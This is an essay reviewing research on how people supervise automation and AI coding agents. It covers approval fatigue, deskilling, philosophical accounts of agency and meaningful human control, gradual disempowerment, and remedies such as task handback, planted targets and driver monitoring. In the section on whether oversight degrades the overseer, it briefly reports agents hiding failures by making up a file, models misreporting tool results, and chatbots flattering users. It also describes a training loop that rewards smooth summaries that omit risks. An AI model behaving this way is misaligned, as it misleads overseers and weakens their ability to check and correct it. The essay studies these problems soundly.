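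A survey of developers found little sign that those who carefully review an agent's code also review its actions more closely. The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, reading secret files and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

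Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjustment for how long and how often they had used agents. It probably reflects some other difference between the groups, such as how much work they delegate or how closely they follow the news about agents, rather than an effect of hearing about problems. More worryingly, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure people or cause other serious harm reported more approvals without close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

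The survey relies on people's reports of their own habits, and it counted anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without checking, which can be reasonable for a familiar command. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents had answered implausibly fast. The survey is good evidence that checking code and checking actions are separate habits, but it doesn't measure how many of the approvals were mistakes.

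Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a diff gives people something concrete to look at, but it may also be that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

In the survey, 57 per cent of users said they monitored the agent's output and intervened when necessary, more than the interviews would suggest. Possible reasons for the difference are that a year had passed between the two, that the tasks were longer, and that people overstate how closely they watch. Sixty-five per cent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

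Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2 per cent. An employer therefore can't assume that people will supervise more closely where the stakes are higher.

### Supervising in order to understand

Watching an agent takes time even when it makes no mistakes, yet some developers choose to do it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers working with agents, had them diagram how they supervised, and then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. They used the results to revise Sheridan's cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.

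Planning and instructing had largely merged, because a developer can write a plan in ordinary language and the agent can act on it directly. Waiting and reviewing the finished work had each become a separate stage. Sheridan's supervisor monitors the machine while it runs, but several of these developers deliberately did something else, such as setting up another agent's task or watching YouTube. They had arranged the work so that they could check it at the end, which is safe only if the agent can't do serious damage in the meantime.

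Learning had changed the most. Many of these developers wrote lessons into a file of instructions for the agent instead of just remembering them. The file can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, and it remains when a developer leaves. But the developer may understand no more than before, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without taking them in.

Some developers noticed this danger and kept certain work for themselves. On Reddit, one described reading the code and talking with the model while it worked, to stay engaged. Another still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand, because this forces you to understand what the agent is building. A third occasionally rewrote a risky function without the agent to "keep the map in my head". These developers treat supervision as a way to keep the knowledge they will need to supervise later.

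It is hard to know how many others do the same, because Park and colleagues chose the discussions that covered supervision the most, and so heard from people who think about it a lot. They had also shown the 19 developers Sheridan's cycle before asking for diagrams, which may have made the diagrams look more like it. Nobody tested whether rewriting a function now and then is enough. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with an AI assistant learned less about a new library, which is a reason to doubt that casual involvement is enough.

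All this checking takes effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of respondents said both. They most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

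### Effort and boredom in other office work

Code is easier to supervise than most office work because a developer can run it and see what happens, while a legal summary or a marketing plan can't be tested that way. The evidence from jobs like law and marketing is mostly about chatbots, which answer one request at a time, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Their effort also shifted from gathering information and writing to verifying the AI's answers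 and fitting them to the job.

Lee and colleagues asked about effort, not ability, so their survey doesn't show that AI makes people worse at thinking, though it is often cited as evidence of that. Someone who uses a calculator puts less effort into long division without necessarily forgetting how to do it. Confidence in the AI may also have been justified, particularly for routine tasks. The survey was done at one time, so it can't show whether confidence reduced thinking or whether people who think less about a task come to trust the AI more. Dell'Acqua's experiment provides better evidence on the cause, because recruiters were randomly assigned an AI and made less effort when they got the better one.

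People can also direct an AI's work without understanding the result. The grower, for example, could decide exactly what she wants from a new pricing spreadsheet and change its colours and headings without knowing how it calculates prices. Researchers at Stanford University studied conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 through a tool that showed them only summary categories. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted the output instead of copying it, but they varied in how much they understood and learned from it. An AI model sorted the conversations and nobody could read the originals to check, so the exact share is uncertain.

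Boredom has received less attention. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues published experiments in which people did a short office task with or without generative AI, then another task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task, but the benefit didn't carry over to the second. Moving from the AI to working alone also left people less motivated and more bored, although they felt more in control.

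People in these experiments became bored when they went back to working by hand, so the results don't show that supervising AI is boring. But people who need to practise a task by hand may find it dull after doing it with AI. The tasks were short and online, and the effect might fade after a few days.

Some evidence suggests that people find a passive role unsatisfying in itself. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compares ways of dividing creative work and warns that passive participation early on can lower both satisfaction and quality, perhaps more so for better writers. Of the developers surveyed in 2026, 72 per cent said that agents made coding more enjoyable, but about a quarter said both that it was more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work.

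### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Drawing on findings like these, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to judge an agent's actions as it works, because they can't test it for every situation beforehand or find every error by looking at the final output. This takes attention, situation awareness, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. But they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of an agent weakens these abilities through repeated approvals, more material than anyone can read and a lack of practice at the task.

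This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, and it combines harms that develop at different speeds. Approval fatigue builds up within a session and a break might reverse it, but a loss of skill would take months to develop and a short break wouldn't fix it. The causes also differ, since reading requests may tire people, while handing over the work deprives them of practice even if someone else does the overseeing.

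The evidence is strongest for short-term harm. The permission study found a decline, but it was small compared with how badly people did from the start. For lasting harm, the paper relies on studies of other uses of AI and on users' own accounts. For example, it cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that they lost an ability. Nobody has yet tracked over months how well people who oversee agents catch errors.

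Mitchell and colleagues add to Bainbridge's account a feedback loop that runs through training. Companies commonly train language models on people's reactions and judge agents partly by whether users approve. If users approve carelessly, training may reward whatever gets approval most easily, such as a short, confident summary that omits awkward details. Such summaries encourage users to read even less closely, which makes the feedback for the next round of training even worse.

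An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose an agent can present a thorough plan that includes the risks or a smooth one that omits them. Attentive users approve 80 per cent of the thorough plans and 50 per cent of the smooth ones. Tired users also approve 80 per cent of the thorough plans, because the risks still give them something to question, but they approve 95 per cent of the smooth ones. If a share *t* of users are tired, the overall approval rate for smooth plans is 50 + 45*t* per cent. Training therefore favours thorough plans until more than two-thirds of users are tired, when the approval rate for smooth plans passes 80 per cent.

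Whether careless approvals start the loop depends on how many there are and how much the company relies on them compared with tests, expert reviewers or other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential and present no experiment on it, but they cite evidence for some of its parts. In one study, chatbots endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. In another, agents that couldn't finish a task sometimes concealed the failure, for instance by making up a file. Neither study shows an agent becoming harder to oversee because its overseers were tired.

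Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent asks its user to authorise actions, whereas a search engine only returns results to evaluate, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They cite research in which better reasoning made models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. This reply is only partly convincing. Experienced users of Claude Code do change how they supervise, though the change may not be an improvement, and a more capable agent can make fewer mistakes overall even if some kinds become more common.

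Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, since some of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But a tired overseer may not read an explanation, and a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer. No display can help someone who doesn't know the subject or has been approving requests all day. The developers who treated a plan as proof of the work, for example, had a form of transparency and used it as a reason to look no further.

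The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this remains unproven, that laws and company policies require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to fix the problem if people prefer smooth, agreeable answers. They add that companies increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from AI models, which removes a possible source of correction. That is a fair worry, but it also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because careless approvals have less influence on the next agent if companies train less on users' approvals.

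## Is supervising a loss of agency or another way of exercising it?

A supervisor who stops paying attention or gets out of practice may miss a failure. Some philosophers think she loses something even if the machine never fails, because she no longer does the work herself. Others reply that she still acts fully when she decides what should happen and answers for the result.

The disagreement is easier to see by comparing two growers. The first, from the earlier examples, sets her own targets, knows why cool nights matter to the fruit and checks each harvest against her plan. Her neighbour has an identical greenhouse, the same software and, so far, equally good tomatoes. Every morning he approves the software's plan for the day. He has never rejected one and could not say what a bad one would look like.

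### From agent to patient

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), argues that relying on robots and AI will make people less like moral agents and more like moral patients. A moral agent takes in information, forms goals and plans, acts on them and can take responsibility for those actions. A moral patient can be helped or harmed, and others owe it duties, but it does not set and pursue moral goals of its own. Young children are mostly patients, while most adults are both. Danaher does not think robots can take away anyone's status as an agent, but he compares agency to a muscle that weakens if people don't use it.

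The first premise of his argument is that suppressing agency threatens the foundations of liberal societies. Rights to liberty presuppose people who can direct their own lives, and much moral progress, such as the recognition of slaves and women, consisted of acknowledging agency that others had denied. The second premise is that robots and AI will suppress agency.

Danaher concedes that losing one activity would not be enough to show a general loss of agency. Someone who no longer drives can exercise her agency elsewhere, and may even have more time for it. He therefore has to show that machines are closing off all the main outlets for agency together, and he discusses paid work, government and private life. He thinks a basic income would not solve the problem, because people would receive a benefit instead of earning it by producing something of value.

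Danaher's example from government is the closest to supervision. An algorithm recommends that an official refuse someone welfare because of suspected fraud. If the official doesn't understand why, and is unable or unwilling to question the recommendation, Danaher considers the official little more than a "rubber stamp". The official still has the authority to decide, but exercises almost no moral judgement.

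This describes the neighbour well, but not the grower, who understands her software's plans and changes them. So even on Danaher's account, the trouble comes from approving without understanding rather than from letting a machine do the work. He predicts from existing trends that officials will generally end up like the neighbour, because algorithms will find patterns that people can't see or challenge.

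Danaher's case is weaker for private life. He mentions dating algorithms and fitness devices, but someone whose watch reminds them to go running still has to run. His conclusion also depends on most people giving in to the temptation to let machines decide for them. He attributes this temptation to psychological biases but does not estimate how many people would resist it.

### Heat without the hearth

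Albert Borgmann's objection applies to the grower as much as to her neighbour. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he described the "device paradigm", in which a device supplies something people want, such as heat, without the involvement that getting it used to require. The blog essay *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk* explains that such machines become easier to use and harder to understand.

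*Devices of Engagement* recounts Borgmann's contrast between central heating and the hearth. People had to chop wood, fill and clean the hearth, and sit around it together. Central heating gives them the warmth without the chores or the gathering. Borgmann called the hearth a focal thing, which an interview in The Christian Century defines as something with a commanding presence that engages a person's body and mind and engages her with others. Its example is a guitar, and learning to play it is a focal practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* adds that focal practices take attention and skill, and that devices tend to displace them.

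This argument holds even if the machine does the job better. The climate computer may keep the plants at a steadier temperature than the grower ever did, but she has still lost her mornings in the rows with the crew, and understanding the graphs does not bring them back. By Borgmann's standard, she and her neighbour have lost much the same thing.

Borgmann identifies a real loss that discussions of control tend to leave out. But chopping wood was hard work, and the people who enjoyed the fire did not always do the chopping. Devices can also make room for engagement, as some dairy farmers found when a milking robot left them free to walk among their cows. And the grower may have lost a pleasant and absorbing way of using agency rather than agency itself.

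Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) gives a reason to think that the two are connected. Braverman and others debated the deskilling of machinists and craftsmen, and Vallor extends that debate to moral skills. People acquire these skills by repeatedly dealing with particular cases, and need them to develop practical wisdom, which is good judgement about what to do.

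Suppose half of a grower's tomato crop fails and she can't fill every restaurant's order. For years she handled shortages by telephone, and from this she learned when to put a small, loyal customer before a large one and how to give bad news honestly. Now an AI agent allocates the crop and writes the apologies. ANU's *TWCF Project Description*, an outline of research on moral automation, connects this problem with Bainbridge's ironies of automation. The system would leave people only the hardest cases, and they would have had little practice making such decisions.

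Vallor presents moral deskilling as a possibility, alongside an equally real but neglected possibility of moral upskilling. She develops the idea of deskilling through examples, including automated weapons and social robots, so how much skill people would lose remains a hypothesis. Practice does not always improve judgement, since someone could favour large customers for twenty years and only get quicker at it. The grower's neighbour would learn nothing by approving every allocation an agent makes, but the grower might learn more from reviewing allocations than from making them in a hurry, as long as she sometimes disagrees.

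Vallor's argument, even as a hypothesis, makes it harder to separate choosing a goal from carrying it out. The grower knows which night temperature to ask for because she spent years seeing what happened when she got it wrong. Her young assistant could copy her targets, but he might not know when to change them.

### Architects, conductors and clients

People credit architects with buildings and conductors with performances, even though others lay the bricks and play the instruments. Both choose a goal, give instructions detailed enough to shape the result, judge the result and answer for it. Delegation also lets them achieve far more than they could alone. By this reasoning, the grower may have more agency at her desk than she had when she cranked the vents by hand, because she now makes decisions about the whole season.

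Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that human work should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. They find this shift in experiments but barely at all in labour-market data. They also report that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, so putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that she contributes anything.

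Comparing most supervisors to a conductor overstates their control. A conductor hears every note and can respond within a beat, which puts him closer to the inner control loop than to the outer one. The architect is a better match for the grower. But an architect relies on builders' judgement as well as their labour, because they can see that a wall is unsafe and refuse to continue. A supervisor who replaces a crew with software may lose that check.

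How much agency people exercise by choosing a goal depends on how much that choice decides. A client who asks for "a nice house" has chosen a goal, but he isn't the architect, because his request leaves most of the design open. The grower who asks for 17 °C decides a good deal, while her neighbour, who accepts whatever plan appears, decides almost nothing.

Choosing a goal is also not enough if the resulting action doesn't express it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment on a building project. If the draft misstates her position, her beliefs and values are intact, but the action taken on her behalf conflicts with them. In real conversations with Claude, they found signs that some people had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it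 wasn't me".

The person with the forest comment, though, would only have needed to read it and correct the mistake, not write it herself. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not always disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. For Sharma and colleagues, a lost skill matters when a person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. The grower can safely forget how to crank a vent, but she still needs to be able to recognise a bad plan.

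The delegation view therefore seems right that people can exercise agency without doing the work by hand, but they need to understand enough about how the machine does it to tell whether the result is what they meant. Borgmann could accept this and still say that something is missing, since people who learn the guitar want to play music as well as hear it.

A stronger defence of delegation would treat the machine as part of the person, so that its work is literally hers. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if he always has it to hand and believes what it contains without checking. But Margondai and colleagues point out that people should check AI output. The notebook test would give the neighbour, who never questions the software, a better claim to its work than the grower has, which is a good reason not to use the test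 to decide who is exercising agency.

### Time for something else

In his later book, *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work but still worries about passivity. His main answer is games, which he defines broadly, following the philosopher Bernard Suits, as activities in which people voluntarily take on avoidable obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make the task hard because she wants to do it that way. A robot that plays better golf does not spoil this for her. Games leave room for skill, achievement and friendship, much as Marx hoped free time would.

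On this view the neighbour may be better off than the grower, who spends most of her week looking at graphs. If his approvals take one minute a day and he spends the rest rehearsing with a brass band, he has a demanding activity that he chose for himself and shares with other people.

But games do little to restore moral agency in Danaher's earlier sense, which involves trying to make the world better. The brass band may be good for the neighbour and his friends, but the people overseeing decisions about food, welfare and law still only click "approve".

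Supervision also often fails to free people from work. The driver of a partly automated car has handed over much of the driving but still can't read a book, and a dairy farmer's robot may still phone him at night. These supervisors do less of the work themselves but must still be ready to step in, so the argument that automation releases people from work applies poorly to them. It is much stronger where machines need no supervisor or where problems can wait until working hours.

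Borgmann was less hopeful that other activities would make up for the lost ones. *Focal Things* (2012), a blog essay, quotes the claim that consumption and focal practices cannot replace each other, and that "if one expands, the other must shrink". This is plausible for television, which takes up the evening, but less so for heating, which takes up nobody's time and may free an evening for practising the guitar. So whether a new activity makes up for a lost one depends largely on how people use the time they gain.

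A full life outside work can make up for a supervisor's dull job, but it doesn't help her supervise the system or notice when it has failed.

### Tracking and tracing

A supervisor who could not detect a failure might seem to control nothing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a standard for deciding such cases. They developed it for autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over these weapons but did not agree on what it meant.

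Their standard does not require anyone to operate the machine directly or to be present when it acts, and being present is not enough to meet it. Someone in the loop may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light comes on, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a process that includes machines as well as a human mind, and derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

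The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if things were different. Suppose a grower wants her picking robots to stop whenever a person is in the row. A robot tracks whether someone is there if it would detect a person who was in the row and would not detect one if the row were empty. It must also respond to her reason for wanting people detected, by stopping when it detects one.

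A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed very good at distinguishing photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but did it by checking for snow in the background. A picking robot might similarly stop for the orange vests that all the staff wear, and have a perfect safety record until it fails to stop for a visitor in a green coat. The grower could help meet the condition by improving the robot or by keeping visitors out, since people can also change the surroundings to suit what the machine can handle.

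The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. This understanding may come before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

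Because one person must meet both parts of the tracing condition, some well-meant arrangements fail it. Suppose the greenhouse software misses frost when a sensor is dirty. The installer knows this but assumes the grower is responsible for checking. The neighbour knows he must answer for the crop but believes the software deals with frost. Neither meets the tracing condition, so unless someone else does, the greenhouse is outside meaningful human control, even while the tomatoes are growing well.

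If the installer accepted responsibility, the neighbour's greenhouse could count as being under human control, because the reasons that the system tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than its operator. But then the control is mainly theirs. The neighbour's approval adds nothing to it, since he would have approved a bad plan as readily as a good one.

Most people who approve requests are at least slightly more likely to refuse dangerous ones. The testers in Anthropic's permission study refused dangerous commands more often than Claude Code users refuse requests in general. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous before review, then at those rates about one in 1,120 approved commands is dangerous, so the review hardly changes the risk.

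The grower, by contrast, has some control even in an area where she can't detect failures. As long as the heating works, the temperature she sets on Monday changes what it does on Thursday. If it fails unnoticed, she has control over what happens only if she prepared for that, for instance by installing a second heater that starts by itself. A supervisor who can't detect failures can therefore still have control, but only over what she arranged beforehand.

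Passing this standard doesn't make a system good. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers may meet both conditions. The standard also leaves open how reliable tracking must be and whose reasons count. An employer might claim that anyone with a manual is "in the position to understand" a system. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people must be able and motivated to do their part in practice, and whether they are is a question for psychologists as well as philosophers.

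They also warn that it can be unfair to hold someone legally responsible for what she couldn't control. This qualifies the idea that answering for results is part of agency. If the crop fails, the neighbour will have to answer to his bank for the debt whether or not he was in charge.

### When everyone delegates

People could collectively lose control even if each of them delegates sensibly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and votes and purchases would have less influence. People might keep their formal authority while AI systems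 drafted, interpreted and carried out the laws.

People could lose agency even if every AI system did what its user asked. Suppose a thousand tomato growers tell their agents to maximise profit, and supermarkets tell theirs to buy the tomatoes that travel best. Within a few years, every grower may be growing the same hard, tasteless variety. None of them wanted this, but any grower who refuses to grow it loses her buyers.

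Kulveit and colleagues think that such changes in different parts of society could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them, possibly leading to human extinction. They have no past case of an economy that doesn't need people, so their nearest comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can matter more than the source of a state's revenue.

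In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and resist. The omission is serious if the scenario is meant as a forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate against the change, and they answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but doesn't show that the people resisting would be likely to win.

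Resistance also depends on people noticing that they have something to resist. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were approved of more often than average. In the tomato example, the growers could agree to keep some of the older varieties, but they would need members who remembered what those tasted like and still knew how to grow them.

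## What keeps supervisors engaged and able to act?

Attention, awareness and skill fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a grower who still knows how to run her greenhouse by hand may have stopped looking at the screen, and more practice with manual control won't fix that. Researchers have tested most of the older remedies at least once, though usually on students or in simulators. Many remedies for people supervising AI agents are still only proposals.

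### Handing the task back

One way to keep someone engaged with an automated task is to have her do it by hand for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. The remaining participants left the gauges to the automatic system throughout.

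Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that later controlled the gauges manually detected significantly more failures afterward, even though the automation was running the gauges again. The manual control took ten minutes of extra work in a ninety-minute experiment.

The timing of extra tasks matters, because a supervisor who is already busy will struggle with one more. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn gave 24 pilots an hour of work that was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and then hard again. Eight pilots had help with holding altitude in the hard phases and took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the easy one. Another eight had extra work in the hard phases and help in the easy one. The last eight had neither. The first group detected far more automation failures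 than the others, and its advantage lasted into the final phase. The second group did no better than the third.

That lasting advantage is hard to interpret because the successful group was also getting help with altitude in the final phase, so its pilots had more attention for the gauges. The 1996 experiment is better evidence that the benefit of a return can last.

But the benefit doesn't always last. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 27 students repeated five-minute turns doing the task manually and compared them with 27 who had none. The first group caught more malfunctions and responded faster during manual control, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. Five-minute turns may be too short to have a lasting effect. The study could also have missed a modest one, because each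 group had only nine students at each level of reliability.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between people and machines as conditions change. On average, these systems improved the handling of failures and related measures by 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). That would put the average person using such a system ahead of about 62 per cent of people without one. The grower can't use this figure to estimate what she would gain by taking back control of the vents every Wednesday, because the studies include both systems that give people more to do and systems that relieve them when they are overloaded.

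Someone also has to decide when to hand the task back. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) explain in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that some researchers measure brain activity, heart rate or eye movements because a supervisor who is only watching gives the software little behaviour to judge her by. In Johnson's analysis, systems that responded to the person's state did best, and systems that responded to poor performance did worst and least consistently. Some people found performance-based switching tiring or worrying, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand. But few employers or operators will want to use electrodes in a control room, and a fixed timetable, though cruder, is much easier to accept.

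Each handover also takes effort. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, considered this a problem for any long-term scheme in which people and computers take turns, and tested a permanent division of the work instead. Twelve pilots watched lights and gauges while a computer found and identified ground targets. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapons themselves than when the computer released them. The extra work apparently made them more responsive, but in the fully automated condition Hancock had also told them to expect a question about how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping count may have slowed them down.

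### Planting things to find

Airport screeners look for bombs that almost never appear. In laboratory searches, people detect a smaller share of the targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When targets are rare, people also examine fewer objects and become more reluctant to report a target.

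Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The machine then displays a message telling the screener that she caught a test image or missed one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes: to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback that real work almost never provides, and to measure their performance.

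*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among tilted L shapes, and one real display in ten contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays, each containing a T, among 250 real ones. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. The program circled the T in each extra display afterwards. The other students got 50 extra displays together in the middle, half of them with a T. Both versions increased the number of real targets students found (*p* < 0.001), and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

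This result is encouraging because other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. Filming people improved their searches overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

The benefit was narrow, though. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they were looking at items that shared features with the planted letter, not inspecting more items overall. An airport that plants only pistols may therefore improve its screeners' detection of pistols more than of other threats. A last experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback alone. This may also be part of why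 handing back a task works, since a person who spends ten minutes fixing every fault herself learns that faults happen.

Planted items slow the work. Students in the first experiment took 8 per cent longer to decide that a real display was empty, on top of the time they spent on the extra displays. Managers may also be tempted to use planted items to rank people on too little evidence. Suppose a screener detects 80 per cent of planted threats on average and sees 25 a month. Chance alone will move her monthly score between about 64 and 96 per cent, so one bad month is weak evidence of poor performance.

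### Watching the driver

In a partly automated car, a camera can track the driver's eyes and head. If she looks away too long, the car warns her, then warns her more insistently, and in some models slows down. The camera should be harder to get around than a sensor in the steering wheel, which Tesla drivers in the study described earlier learned to get around by nudging the wheel.

Many carmakers have done a poor job of keeping drivers engaged. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings assess design, so they don't show how many crashes better safeguards would prevent. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. Four months later, after further crashes in cars that had the update, the safety regulator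 opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

Monitoring may not be enough even when it works. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some still crashed because they expected the car to act. A camera could have helped the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, but not these drivers.

### Breaks and rotation

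Mackworth found in the 1940s that a half-hour break could restore an observer's performance. How often people need a break depends on the work. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on airport security, cites a study of checkpoint screeners whose detection of projected threats fell after only ten minutes when they were busy. A break schedule based only on time would not account for how busy the screeners were.

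Breaks are expensive because someone else has to take over supervision. May Mobility's remote staff get ten minutes off for every 75 worked, so each seat needs cover for about 12 per cent of the shift. Rotating people between different jobs wastes less time, but each newcomer starts without knowing what has been happening. A break can only restore people to how well they performed when fresh, which can itself be poor. In Anthropic's permission study, even testers who saw the dangerous command early usually approved it.

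### Showing what the machine is doing

An attentive supervisor still needs to see what the system is doing, which designers call transparency. The grower's temperature graph didn't reveal the jammed vent, but a display that also showed "boiler at 95 per cent to hold 17 °C" would have revealed it hours before the crop got cold.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In two experiments, displays showed what automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks (which block unsafe actions), were doing to individual parts of the plant. These displays appeared to help the crews. In a third experiment, software carried out the steps of operating procedures and showed what it was doing on its own displays, but the benefits did not appear.

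A possible reason is that the displays help with different kinds of question. An operator can see at a glance whether the computer has closed a valve. To judge whether software is right to move on to step 14, she has to think through the procedure herself, and a display can only give her the facts she needs. The experiments also used different software and displays, so this explanation needs its own test. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency helps with automation that behaves like an agent. This gives reason to doubt that a longer activity log will solve the problem with AI agents, which also choose and carry out sequences of steps.

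Other displays aim to bring people up to date. Hancock and colleagues describe an experiment in which sounds and visual signals alerted the operator of a remotely controlled rover to changes in the automation. Operators performed better and lost less awareness with these signals. Hancock and colleagues call such findings "hints" and suggest combining good displays with training that teaches operators how the automation works and to expect surprises.

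*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids that Scott and colleagues designed for people who return to supervising several drones after an interruption. One replays recent events quickly, and the other marks them on a timeline. Something similar might help a remote assistant who joins a stopped robotaxi without knowing how it got there, although a ten-second replay is long when she is supposed to answer within seconds.

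### Making people practise

Supervisors can forget what to do, and better displays don't fix that. American law requires reactor operators and airline pilots to stay in practice, and Gan and Gan set out the rules. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, roughly a ninth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Each year, every licence holder also takes an operating test and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

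Airline pilots, like reactor operators, must also pass regular tests. These matter because counting shifts and landings shows only that someone was there. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study landed about three times as often as the American rule requires, yet about a quarter of them flew outside the limits for a licence test. Landing also doesn't exercise some of a pilot's skills, such as working out a position from radio beacons, which gave Casner's pilots so much trouble.

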